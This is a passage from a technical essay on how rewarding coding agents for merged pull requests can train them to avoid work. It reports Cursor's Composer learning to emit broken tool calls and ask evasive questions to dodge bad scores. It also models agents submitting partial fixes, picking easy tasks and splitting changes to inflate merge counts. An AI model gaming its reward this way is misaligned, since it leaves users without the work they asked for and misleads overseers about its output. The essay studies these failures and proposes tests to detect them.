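The easy task produces more merges, and each merge makes the action that led to it more likely. But the probabilities of all possible actions on a task must add up to 1, so they can't all rise. If every approach to a task merges equally often, the updates cancel on average. The reward therefore shifts the agent's behaviour on average only when some approaches to the same task merge more often than others.

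To put numbers on this, let the agent choose between approaches A and B on each task, and let one adjustable weight per task set the log-odds of choosing A. The expected push toward A is then x(1 − x)(R_A − R_B), where x is the current probability of A, and R_A and R_B are the average rewards of the two approaches. With x at one half:

| Task | A merges | B merges | Average | Push toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
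| Easy | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.025 |
| Hard | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.050 |

The hard task has a lower average reward, but training pushes the agent more strongly toward the higher-reward approach there, because the choice of approach affects the reward more. The averages don't affect the strength of this push.

Operators usually go a step further and subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on the task, from each reward. The baseline b(s) may depend on the task but not on what the agent did. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

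E[∇ log π(a | s) · b(s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The middle step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π, and the last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while a good baseline makes individual updates less noisy. With a baseline of 0.80, the easy task gives +0.20 for a merge and −0.80 for a rejection. The hard task, with a baseline of 0.64, gives +0.36 and −0.64, so the average score on each task is zero.

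A common baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task. Terven and colleagues average only the other attempts. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) includes the attempt itself, which shrinks the expected gradient slightly without changing its direction. Neither method suits merges well, because maintainers won't review eight pull requests for one issue. An operator would more likely use as the baseline a merge probability predicted from the issue and the repository. The prediction must not use the size of the submitted change, because the agent chose that size, so the proof above would no longer apply.

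Even when tasks are assigned, easy ones can slow learning on hard ones. If every attempt at a task fails, each reward equals the group average and the update is zero. When attempts at a kind of task are merged one time in twenty, four attempts all fail 81% of the time. Qu and colleagues compared training a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 hard maths problems, which it almost never solved, with training it on the same problems mixed with 256 easier ones. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below where it did when trained on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were even easier, it solved even fewer of the hard ones.

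Ray interference occurs when a single set of weights serves all tasks and training favours those where the model already earns reward. *Ray Interference* (2019) suggests detecting it by checking whether progress stalls on some parts of the problem while others improve. For a coding agent, that means plotting results separately for each difficulty level. A model held back in this way has failed to learn the hard tasks rather than learned to avoid them, though its overall merge rate might look the same in either case.

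### When the agent controls what gets counted

The argument fails if the agent picks tasks from a backlog. The situation is then the backlog, and choosing a task is an action, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.64 is now between two actions in the same situation. When the agent is equally likely to pick either task, the push toward the easy one is 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04. This push shrinks as the agent's preference for the easy task grows, but it never reverses, so with enough training the agent almost always picks the easy task. Subtracting one baseline for the whole backlog doesn't change this. Subtracting 0.80 from the easy task's reward and 0.64 from the hard one's would remove the preference, but that changes the reward itself, because the amount subtracted depends on the agent's choice.

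Missing records can have a similar effect even when users assign every task. Suppose the agent can give up before opening a pull request, the training data contain only the pull requests it opened, and the operator subtracts the overall average of 0.72 from every reward. A pull request for the hard task then scores 0.64 − 0.72 = −0.08 on average, while one for the easy task scores +0.08. Giving up leaves no record, so it has no direct effect on training. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to open pull requests for hard tasks and more likely to open them for easy ones.

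If the operator had recorded each abandoned task as a 0, giving up would have scored −0.72 and the agent would have learned to keep trying. The baseline is the same in both cases, but it is harmless only if the data include every action it applies to. The operator therefore has to log attempts from the moment of assignment, including those the agent abandons.

### Repairing one place out of twelve

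An agent can also decide how much of an assigned task to do. Suppose a bug affects 12 places in a codebase. A pull request that fixes one of them has a 0.80 probability of being merged, because it is short and correct and the reviewer may not know about the other 11. One that fixes all 12 has a 0.60 probability.

Both are actions on the same task, so the policy gradient compares them directly and favours the partial fix by 0.20. Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change this difference, since (0.80 − b) − (0.60 − b) = 0.20. If the operator multiplies all rewards for the bug by 5 because it is hard, the difference grows to 1.00. No adjustment that is constant for the task can reverse the preference, except a negative multiplier, which would punish merges. This limits what difficulty-adjusted rewards can achieve, because they correct for which task the agent has but not for how much of it the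 agent completes.

A penalty for rejections increases the partial fix's advantage. If a merge earns +1 and a rejection earns −c, the partial fix's expected reward is higher than the full repair's by 0.20 × (1 + c), which is 0.80 when c is 3. At that penalty the full repair has an expected reward of −0.60, so the agent would get more reward by declining the bug than by repairing it completely.

The preference for the partial fix reverses if reviewers notice that it is incomplete and reject more than a quarter of the partial fixes they would otherwise have merged, because its merge probability then falls below 0.60. It also reverses if a merged partial fix receives less than 75% of the credit for a merged full repair, since 0.75 × 0.80 is 0.60. Credit in proportion to the places repaired would meet that condition, giving the partial fix an expected reward of 0.80 × 1/12, or 0.07, against 0.60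 for the full repair, but someone has to know there are twelve places to assign it.

Tests can supply some of that knowledge. Masud and colleagues recommend using test results as the main reward for resolving issues wherever a repository has tests, with preference-based signals as a supplement. The operator can withhold credit for a merge until tests covering all 12 places pass, but if the tests cover only the place in the original bug report, a partial fix will pass too.

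The agent can learn the partial fix only if it sometimes submits one. If it does so 5% of the time, the initial push is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20, or about 0.01, which is about a fifth of what it would be at 50%. The habit would therefore develop slowly at first and then speed up, and a short training run might end before anyone noticed it.

### The unmeasured part of the job

Economists studied the same problem in people long before anyone trained coding agents. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between several activities, some of which the employer can't measure. The burden on the worker depends only on the total attention, so a bonus for one activity draws attention away from the others. The paper gives the example of teachers who earn bonuses for test scores and may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which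 the tests don't cover.

In the model's best-known result, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract made up of a fixed payment and a bonus proportional to measured performance sets the bonus to zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

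A coding agent's merges are measured, but the completeness of its changes often isn't. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave merges out of the reward and rely on the model's habits from earlier training. The strict result doesn't apply here, because repairing one place out of twelve usually has some value. A better fit is the more general finding that the bonus for a measured activity should be weaker when the other activities competing for the worker's attention are harder to measure.

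In the same model, a merge reward would be safe if effort on the measured activity made the unmeasured one easier, because a bonus for the first would then encourage both. When a project's reviewers check every fix against the original request, finishing the work is part of getting it merged, so the conflict mostly disappears. Where it remains, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can restrict the competing activities instead of changing the pay. An operator can do this by assigning tasks instead of letting the agent choose them.

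### Training on merged pull requests only

Some training methods discard failed attempts and train the model to reproduce only the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning, and for coding agents the filter is usually a set of tests. *SWE-smith* (2025) trained a student model only on a stronger model's successful runs. *Marathoner* (2026) used the same kind of filter. One model attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the developers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, about a quarter of the total if each program made one attempt per task. The examples can also come from human work. Zhu and colleagues collected 16.4 million pull requests and removed the 24.5% that were unmerged.

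The filter changes the mix of tasks. If an agent makes 1,000 attempts at easy tasks that merge with probability 0.80 and 1,000 at hard tasks that merge with probability 0.20, the training set contains about 800 easy examples and 200 hard ones, a ratio of four to one.

Reinforcement learning with a separate baseline for each kind of task would score each easy merge in the same 2,000 attempts at +0.20 and each hard merge at +0.80. The 800 easy merges then total +160, as do the 200 hard ones, and the rejections total −160 in each group. The hard tasks therefore carry as much weight as the easy ones, and the 800 failed attempts at them provide information about what to avoid.

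The bias appears in practice, at least in mathematics. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined a training set built by sampling the same number of solutions for every problem and keeping the correct ones. Problems at the hardest of five difficulty levels were the largest group among the original problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions kept. The set contained no solution for 51.1% of these hardest problems.

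A four-to-one training set gives the model a quarter as many examples of hard tasks as of easy ones, but that alone doesn't make it avoid a hard task that a user assigns. The consequences are more serious if the examples also record the agent's choices. Suppose an agent starts by picking easy and hard tasks equally often, and each round of training makes it pick them in the same proportions as in its merged examples. The share of easy tasks rises to 80% after one round, 94% after two and 98% after three. For the bug with 12 affected places, where the merge probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60, the share of partial fixes would rise from 50% to 57% after one round and 95% after ten. These figures assume that the merge probabilities stay the same and that the model copies the proportions in its training set exactly.

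The usual remedy for the skew between tasks is to make more attempts at the hard ones. Tong and colleagues sample solutions until every problem has the same number of correct ones, or until the harder problems have more, up to a limit. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which the number of attempts rises from 2 to 10 to 100 with difficulty, and *EvoCUA* (2026) sets the number for each task from the agent's current success rate. These extra attempts use only compute when a program checks the answers, but with merges they take up maintainers' time. To obtain 800 merged examples of the hard tasks above, the agent would have to open 4,000 pull requests, and maintainers would reject 3,200 of them.

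Another option is to train on the sound parts of failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of a coding agent's failed runs. During training, the agent saw the bad steps as context but did not learn to reproduce them. This raised the share of benchmark issues solved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when they discarded failed runs. The gain is modest, but the method needs no further attempts, so it would add no work for maintainers. It wouldn't correct the preference for partial fixes, because a merged partial fix counts as a success and would not be judged.

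## Testing whether an agent avoids hard work

The closest evidence from production that agents learn to avoid hard work comes from Composer, Cursor's agent model. While training it on users' reactions, Cursor found two ways Composer avoided bad scores by not doing the work. Both faults could also arise under a merge reward, though Cursor did not use one.

### Two faults in Composer's reward

Composer calls tools to read files or run terminal commands, and some of its calls are malformed and can't run. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward.

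Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 10% chance of success on some task. A valid attempt then scores −0.8 on average, while a broken call has no effect on the weights. Training therefore makes broken calls more likely, which is the missing-records problem from the previous section. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scored −1 in this example, a valid attempt would score higher on average.

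The second, subtler fault was that Composer learned to defer risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, so it can't lose reward for code it doesn't write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fault through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It has not said what the quirk was or published the new formula.

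Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. Avoidance may be harder to catch than cheating, because a question about a difficult task can look like ordinary care. To separate useful questions from evasive ones, a tester can write a clear and a vague version of each task. Useful questions should mostly be about the vague versions. If the agent asks more questions as the clear tasks get harder, it is probably putting off the edit.

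### Evidence from code completion

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot's code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions. GitHub gives no measurement of this effect. It now also optimises for the number of characters that a programmer accepts and keeps in the final code. A later model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

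Suppose programmers accept a 10-character suggestion 60% of the time and a 100-character one 30% of the time, and keep whatever they accept. The acceptance rate favours the short suggestion, but the expected number of retained characters is 6 for the short one and 30 for the long one. Counting characters can reward padding, however. An early version of GitHub's model, trained by reinforcement learning, produced overly long completions with too many comments, and GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say that the character count caused this, but replacing a reward for merges with one for merged lines would probably carry a similar risk.

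Jain's results showed that Cursor's Tab model learned to make fewer suggestions. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports that GitHub also reduced the number of suggestions from a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The last column of the table multiplies the two reported changes, assuming that both are relative and that the two models in each pair had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion.

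| Model release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In the Tab release and the May release, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. The May reduction was deliberate, because developers had complained of too many suggestions. In November, programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions but also hid suggestions less often. None of these figures shows whether the models stopped making difficult suggestions in particular.

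An agent's inaction may come from its training data rather than its reward. GitHub trained its first attempt at a next-edit model on internal pull requests, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. It performed worse than a model without this training. GitHub attributes this to the data, which showed only the final state of each change and didn't record the order of edits or any abandoned work. An agent trained on merged pull requests could become overcautious for similar reasons.

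A model can avoid rejection by offering less or nothing, whether it writes completions or pull requests. But offering nothing matters more when a user has assigned an issue, and feedback is much faster for completions. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs at most two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. In dotnet/runtime, maintainers took a median of about two days to merge one of the agent's pull requests. Avoidance would probably develop more slowly under a merge reward, and operators might also take longer to notice it.

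Avoidance is easier to test for when a filter outside the model controls whether a suggestion appears. Jain cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot used such a filter, a logistic regression with 11 inputs, and showed nothing when the filter's score fell below 15%. A tester could switch off such a filter and see what the model would have suggested. Tab's tendency to stay silent is in the model's weights, as a merge-trained agent's tendency to avoid hard work would be, so a tester has no separate filter to switch off.

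### The before-and-after test

A tester can instead compare two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, from before and after merge training. Both receive the same hard tasks under two sets of instructions:

- **Free:** the agent may decline, ask a question or do only part of the work.
- **Forced:** the agent must submit a complete change, and anything else counts as a failure.

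The tester should choose the tasks before seeing how either checkpoint does on them. Choosing tasks that the earlier checkpoint happened to fail would make the later one look better by chance. Hidden tests that cover the whole task should decide whether a change succeeds, because reviewers might accept a partial fix.

For each run, the tester records whether the agent attempted the task, whether the attempt succeeded, and its scope (the share of the requested work it completed). An attempt is a submitted change that addresses at least part of the task. Composer's faults show that an agent can fail to attempt a task without refusing it, so the tester should also record questions, invalid tool calls, empty pull requests and runs that simply stop.

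The following invented results for 200 hard tasks show why both conditions are necessary.

| | Before training | After training, if it avoids | After training, if it has lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts when free | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| Successes when free | 72 | 44 | 44 |
| Success rate when attempting | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Successes when forced | 76 | 76 | 44 |

After training, the agent's success rate on the tasks it attempts rises from 40% to 55%, so a dashboard that counts only submitted work would show an improvement. But the agent finishes 44 tasks instead of 72. Only the forced condition can show whether the agent is avoiding tasks or has lost the ability to do them, because both would produce the same results in the free condition.

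If forced successes stay at 76, the agent can still do the work but often declines it. If they fall to 44, training has reduced its ability, and the agent finishes as many tasks when free to decline as when forced to try. Both changes can happen together, in which case forced successes fall, but by less than successes when the agent is free to decline.

Measuring the scope of each change reveals partial fixes, which a count of attempted tasks would miss. Suppose both checkpoints attempt every task, but the later one repairs only three of 12 affected places when it can choose how much to do, and all 12 when it is required to make the full repair. The later checkpoint has learned to do less of each task without losing any ability.

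Instructions can't guarantee effort in the forced condition, and an agent that submits a token change will appear to have lost ability. The tester can look for signs of this, such as fewer files read or fewer test runs than before. The tester can also fine-tune a copy of the later checkpoint on a few completed hard tasks that aren't in the test. If success in the forced condition quickly returns to its earlier level, the skill was probably still there.

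If an agent declines more hard tasks after being trained on merges, two comparisons help to identify the cause. The first is with easy tasks. If the agent also declines more of those, it has become more cautious in general. The second is with a third checkpoint, trained on the same tasks for as long but rewarded for passing tests that cover each whole task. If that checkpoint declines hard tasks just as often, the merge reward is probably not responsible. If rejections are penalised, the tester should also calculate which tasks are too unlikely to be merged for an attempt to raise the expected reward. An agent that declines only those tasks is doing what the reward favours, and the designer should reconsider the penalty.

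The number of tasks limits what the tester can conclude. With 200 tasks and a forced success rate of 38% for both checkpoints, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points if the runs are independent. The true rate could therefore have fallen considerably even though the measured rate is unchanged. To narrow the interval to 3 points either way, the tester would need about 2,000 tasks per checkpoint, though giving both checkpoints the same tasks should reduce that number.

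### Incomplete work in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft's engineers sometimes informally reproduced the forced condition by telling Copilot's coding agent to continue. In the cleanup of obsolete compiler conditions described earlier, the agent at first searched only part of the code and left many of the conditions in the tests. When an engineer told it to search the whole repository, it found and fixed the rest. The agent could therefore do the work, but the first instruction had not been enough to make it do so.

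Another case looks more like a limit on ability. An engineer asked the agent to bring test coverage of an XML cryptography library as close to 100% as possible. Its first tests brought coverage to 71.8%, and it raised that to 74.7% when asked for much better coverage. The engineer then told it to keep going until it reached 90%, but it stopped at 74.9%. After two more prompts, one of them to focus on error paths, coverage was 75.1%. It is unclear from the coverage figures alone whether the agent didn't know how to reach the remaining code or stopped early each time.

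The clearest example of a partial fix that maintainers merged involves Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A developer reported that the decoder wrongly rejected small output buffers when the input contained whitespace. The agent added a missing condition and wrote tests. Reviewers asked for more tests, then merged the change. The developer later realised that the problem had other variations, reopened the issue and submitted a second pull request, which left the agent's fix unchanged.

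A simple merge reward would have given the agent full credit for the Base64 fix. But the agent had repaired what the issue described, and even the developer who reported the bug hadn't yet seen the other variations. Microsoft says the agent carries out the immediate request without trying to infer a broader goal, which is desirable in some circumstances and frustrating in others. A reviewer who wanted a narrow change could reasonably have objected if the agent had rewritten the whole decoder.

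In the Windows cryptography pull request, described earlier as a vague task, the agent did attempt the difficult part. Its first version had tangled conditional code, and it needed several rounds of feedback to separate the code by platform. It couldn't test the result on Windows at the time, and the change also made compiled programs larger. Microsoft concluded that the agent struggles with architectural judgement, such as foreseeing how a decision will affect other platforms. The attempt failed because of the agent's limited ability and its testing environment, not because it avoided the work.

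Few review comments asked for more work. Microsoft used a language model to classify the human comments on merged pull requests, and the model labeled 121 (2.4%) as requests to expand the scope and 92 (1.8%) as questions about the approach or design. These counts exclude pull requests that maintainers closed without merging, and reviewers can't comment on missing work they don't notice.

Maintainers chose the agent's tasks, so they influenced how much architectural work it received. Microsoft advises engineers not to assign it issues that need deep architectural decisions. A shortage of such work in the agent's record is not evidence that the agent avoids it. These cases also do not link the agent's narrow scope to a merge reward.

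### Refactoring and architecture across projects

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. If agents avoided structural work, we might expect their refactoring to consist mostly of local edits, such as renaming a variable inside a function. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Refactoring* by comparing agents' refactoring of Java projects with earlier data on refactoring by people. They analysed 32,611 refactoring operations by agents, taken from 3,907 commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages stated an intention to refactor.

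| Level of refactoring | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| High: changes only signatures, such as a method's name or parameters | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium: changes signatures and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low: changes only the code inside | 27.6% | 24.4% |

Agents do slightly more local editing than people, but it makes up only about a quarter of their refactoring. The "high-level" category includes changes that leave the system's design the same, such as renaming a method, which counts as high-level because other code has to use the new name. Moving a class is closer to architectural work and accounts for 5.3% of agents' operations. But five commits contain almost a third of those moves, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents usually do.

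Agents and people differ more in their reasons for refactoring than in the operations they use. Removing duplicated code was the main purpose of 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people. Reuse was the main purpose of 4.6% of the agents' commits, compared with 12.9% for people. Horikawa and colleagues take this as a sign that agents focus on local cleanup instead of restructuring whole systems. The comparison is weak because a language model assigned the agents' purposes from commit messages and other data, while the figures for people come from earlier research on Microsoft developers. The model also tended to use "maintainability" as a catch-all, so some work on duplication may have been counted there. OpenAI's Codex wrote 94% of the pull requests in the study, so the results may not apply to other agents.

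Some evidence suggests that agents don't habitually do the minimum. More than a third of the refactoring operations that Horikawa and colleagues detected were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring, so agents apparently often tidied nearby code while working on something else. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that, across several programming languages, agents' and people's pull requests differ relatively little in the number of lines added or changed. They differ more in how the work is divided into commits and how many files it touches.

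There is better evidence that agents have trouble with structural requirements. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average when tasks added more structural constraints, such as required layers or rules for accessing data. Researchers assigned the tasks, so the agents' choice of tasks can't explain the drop. The paper's review of earlier work also reports that giving a language model an architecture document made its code conform better to the intended design, so part of the difficulty may be missing information. These comparisons don't show whether rewarding merges in training makes agents better or worse at such work.

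A merge can also hide structural problems in an agent's work that people fixed beforehand. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 214 agent pull requests needed revision before merging, and 58 of them (27.1%) needed refactoring. Some of this work removed duplicated code or changed the agent's architectural decisions. In one case, a reviewer found the same start-up logic in several places and moved it into a shared service. A tester applying the before-and-after test to architecture should therefore score the agent's submission before anyone revises it. The tests should also check structure, for example by confirming that the interface never accesses the database directly.

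### Agents that find their own work

Some agents look for maintenance work without waiting for a user to assign an issue. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), a series of posts about agents the company runs on its own code, describes a workflow that looks for functions in the wrong file. Another finds the largest source file and, if it is too long, proposes how to split it. Both write up their findings as issues, which other agents turn into pull requests. A third workflow reviews the external code modules a project uses.

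| Workflow | Merged pull requests | Share of those proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced functions | 112 of 142 | 79% |
| Largest file | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| External modules | 58 of 74 | 78% |

The workflows find structural work, and people merge most of the changes. One split reduced a file from 928 lines to 133 by moving code into separate modules. But these agents didn't choose structural work from an open list. The large-file workflow has instructions to take the largest file, open at most one issue and skip its run if an earlier issue is still open. In GitHub's example of the module workflow, a person asked a planning agent to turn a report into tasks, and it produced five. The high merge rates come from the company's own project and don't show what an agent would pick if it were rewarded for merges.

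Repo Assist leaves more of the choice to the agent. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes an assistant that labels issues, answers questions, proposes fixes and makes engineering improvements, while the maintainer reviews its pull requests. It used to give each kind of task an equal turn. In *Adding Weighted Task Selection to a GitHub Agentic Workflow*, Syme (2026) replaced that with weights that depend on the state of the repository. The agent now labels issues when many have no labels and turns to engineering when the backlog is clear. A week of nothing but labelling could therefore be a result of the weights rather than a sign that the agent is avoiding hard work.

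In *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance*, Syme reports on Repo Assist, a proactive agent used in 13 open-source repositories, many of them largely dormant before. In these repositories, 578 issues were closed and the pull request merge rate rose tenfold. Syme identifies the rate at which maintainers decide to act as the most important factor in the results. An agent rewarded for merges across these projects could therefore score higher by favouring those with active maintainers, regardless of how difficult the work was.

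Avoidance is easier to detect when the agent has a written rule for selecting tasks. In the large-file workflow, an auditor can list the source files on a given day and check whether the agent took the largest. If the agent can choose freely, the operator should save the whole backlog each time it picks a task. A tester can then offer the same backlogs to checkpoints from before and after merge training and compare how hard their chosen tasks are.

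## Telling artificial splitting from sensible division of work

Rewarding an agent for each merge can encourage it to open four pull requests where one would do. Careful engineers also divide their work, so an auditor has to distinguish artificial splitting from sensible division.

### Why smaller pull requests are often better

Google's *Small CLs* recommends that each changelist, or CL, the company's name for a proposed change, contain one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but the number of files also matters, so a 200-line change might be fine in one file and too large across 50. Reviewers may reject a change just for being too large.

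Reviewers get through small changes sooner, and if a bug appears later there is less code to search. Google also wants changes to be small so that they are easier to undo, because other teams quickly start to depend on new code. *Avoid large pull requests* (Osmani, 2019) adds that small pull requests are less likely to conflict with other people's work.

The research on review quality is more about changes that mix purposes than about long changes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which participants answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it as separate groups of related edits.

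Jiang and colleagues tested whether such grouping also helps agents. They took 453 agent-written patches that had broken a working test, divided each into a series of commits by purpose, and gave the series to another agent to repair. The success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% with one repair model and from 30.8% to 36.0% with another. The repair agents also learned which commit had probably caused the failure, so the grouping doesn't explain the whole gain. Since these groups were commits, an agent could provide the same benefit within a single pull request.

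Dividing work has drawbacks too. Google concedes that a series of small changes can be harder to understand as a whole, and that some of its engineers dislike the preference for them. The software company Rootly dropped its limit of a couple of hundred lines per change, and in *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* (May 2026) it argues that the possible damage from a change matters more than its line count. It rates a 3,000-line feature as low risk if the feature is switched off for customers and touches no shared interfaces or database structure, but rates a 12-line change as high risk if it alters an index on a table of 50 million rows.

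Rootly also asked agents for chains of small pull requests, and found that comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth. The company gives no data, and its approach relies on releasing features gradually, which some projects can't do. Still, its examples are a good reason not to reward small size for its own sake.

### How much splitting pays

Suppose a feature needs 400 lines, and take the dotnet/runtime merge rates as rough probabilities. One 400-line pull request has a 64% chance of merging, so it yields 0.64 expected merges. Four 100-line pull requests have a 75% chance each, so together they yield 3.0. Most of the gain comes from counting the same work four times, since the four would yield 2.56 even if each had only a 64% chance. Splitting would increase expected merges as long as each part had more than a 16% chance of merging.

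If the four outcomes were independent, all four parts would merge 31.6% of the time (0.75⁴). The agent's expected score would be almost five times as high, but the chance of a finished feature would fall by half.

The outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because the parts share a design and probably a reviewer. A reviewer who merges the first part has a reason to want the rest, but may close all four if they dislike the design. The chance that all four merge could be anywhere from 0 to 75%, depending on how the outcomes are related, but the expected number of merges is 3.0 in every case.

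Splitting also seems unlikely to give each part a 0.75 chance, since that rate comes mostly from tasks that needed only 51–100 lines. The 11-point gap between the two rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 22 points. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) links splitting a task into concrete steps to a higher chance of a merge, but such steps may be easier to write for easier tasks.

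A penalty for rejections does little to discourage splitting. If each rejection subtracts c from the reward, the expected reward is 0.64 − 0.36c for the whole change and 3 − c for the four parts together. Splitting has the higher expected reward until c reaches about 3.7, and by then the agent would do better to attempt nothing.

Splitting a change may make more work for reviewers. Dividing it into four saves review time only if the parts take, on average, less than a quarter as long to review as the whole.

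### Agents often combine purposes instead

The available evidence doesn't show agents splitting work for credit, and some of it suggests that they combine tasks more often than people do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* classified 213 merged Claude Code pull requests from spring 2025 and 221 that people had written in the same projects. It found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agent's pull requests and 12.2% of the human ones.

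Much of this bundling may be good practice. The most common combinations were a feature with tests (9.0%), refactoring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). Google tells its engineers to keep tests in the same change as the code they cover.

Some bundling is plainly excessive. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that changed 16,881 lines in 89 files when the issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code. But agents don't bundle more than people in every respect. On a benchmark of Java issues, they mixed refactoring into 21.43% of their patches, compared with 36.72% for people. The benchmark used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected one patch per issue, so agents could not split their work into several patches.

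Copilot's agent had little opportunity to split work artificially in dotnet/runtime either, because it could open a pull request only when a maintainer asked for one. The user of such a tool decides how to divide the work. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes experienced developers who deliberately give agents tasks small enough to review.

As with partial fixes, an agent can learn to split work into separate pull requests only if it sometimes does so. The risk is greater when the agent can open any number of pull requests. In a forum discussion titled *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to an open-source project worried that they could top its leaderboard by having an agent open many small pull requests of little value. This is a prediction about a person using an agent, and the contributor doesn't report that anyone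 has done it.

### Two ways to divide one feature

Google's guide uses the example of a calculator app with four layers: a data model, a service that does the arithmetic, an API (the interface other code uses to call the service) and a client with buttons. Someone might open an issue requesting multiplication and division.

A sensible agent might open two pull requests. One adds multiplication to every layer, with tests. The other does the same for division, including a check for division by zero.

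An agent splitting for credit might open four pull requests. The first adds arithmetic code for both operations without a check for division by zero, the second adds that check, the third adds tests, and the fourth adds the API and buttons. If maintainers merge the first three and close the last, a reward that counts merges gives this agent 3 and the sensible one 2, even though users of this agent's calculator still can't multiply or divide.

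| Test | Two pull requests | Four pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Does each part work and have a purpose alone? | Yes, each adds an operation that people can use | No, nobody can use the arithmetic without buttons |
| Do the parts share one issue? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a later part repair an earlier one? | No | Yes, the second adds the missing check |
| If the work stops early, does unused code remain? | No | Yes, nothing calls the arithmetic code |

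Linux kernel documentation includes a version of the first test, which is that each patch should be "justifiable on its own merits". An auditor can build the project after each part, run its tests, and ask a reviewer who hasn't seen the later parts what that part is for.

Parts can fail this test by accident. Jiang and colleagues used four existing methods, none of which was rewarded for merges, to divide 131 agent-written patches by purpose. Depending on the method, 20.6% to 37.4% of the resulting series included a step after which the project's tests would not load. In a simplified example, one edit replaces the "local" storage option with "sqlite" and another makes "sqlite" the default. Either edit alone crashes the program, so they belong together, while an unrelated change to the logging level can go separately.

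An auditor can use shared issues to find pull requests to examine together, but both artificial and sensible splits can share an issue. Only 464 of the agent's 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime linked to an issue, so the auditor should also use the operator's logs to group pull requests by the user's original request, and look for overlapping files.

To test for repairs, the auditor can measure how much of each later part changes or completes code from an earlier one. Some repairs have a legitimate cause, since reviewers may have asked for the follow-up or somebody may have found a bug after the merge. The agent's logs can help distinguish these cases from artificial splitting. If the follow-up code was already in the agent's working copy when it opened the first pull request, the agent held back finished work.

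Unused code needs more careful interpretation because respected guides disagree about it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* advises developers to make new code active immediately. If the last patch in a series switches everything on, a search for the patch that caused a fault will point to that one, even if the bug is in an earlier patch. Google allows engineers to divide the calculator by layer, which can leave the lower layers unused until the buttons are added. It also recommends hiding a feature behind a flag when a half-finished version would be unsafe.

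The first part of a divided change may go unused until the next part is merged. An auditor could therefore set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, and count code as a sign of artificial splitting only if it is still unused by then and no next part is under review. A plan written before the first pull request also helps, since the auditor can check whether the agent completed it. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, suggests a design document for a series of changes to give reviewers context.

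The auditor should read the agent's instructions before blaming the reward. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that is instructed to aim for roughly 10 changed lines and split anything larger. People also split work too finely without being rewarded for it. Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a developer who posted edits to a single file as 500 patches. A before-and-after test with the same instructions would give good evidence of artificial splitting if pull requests per finished task rose while neither review time nor faults fell.

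### Changing what earns credit

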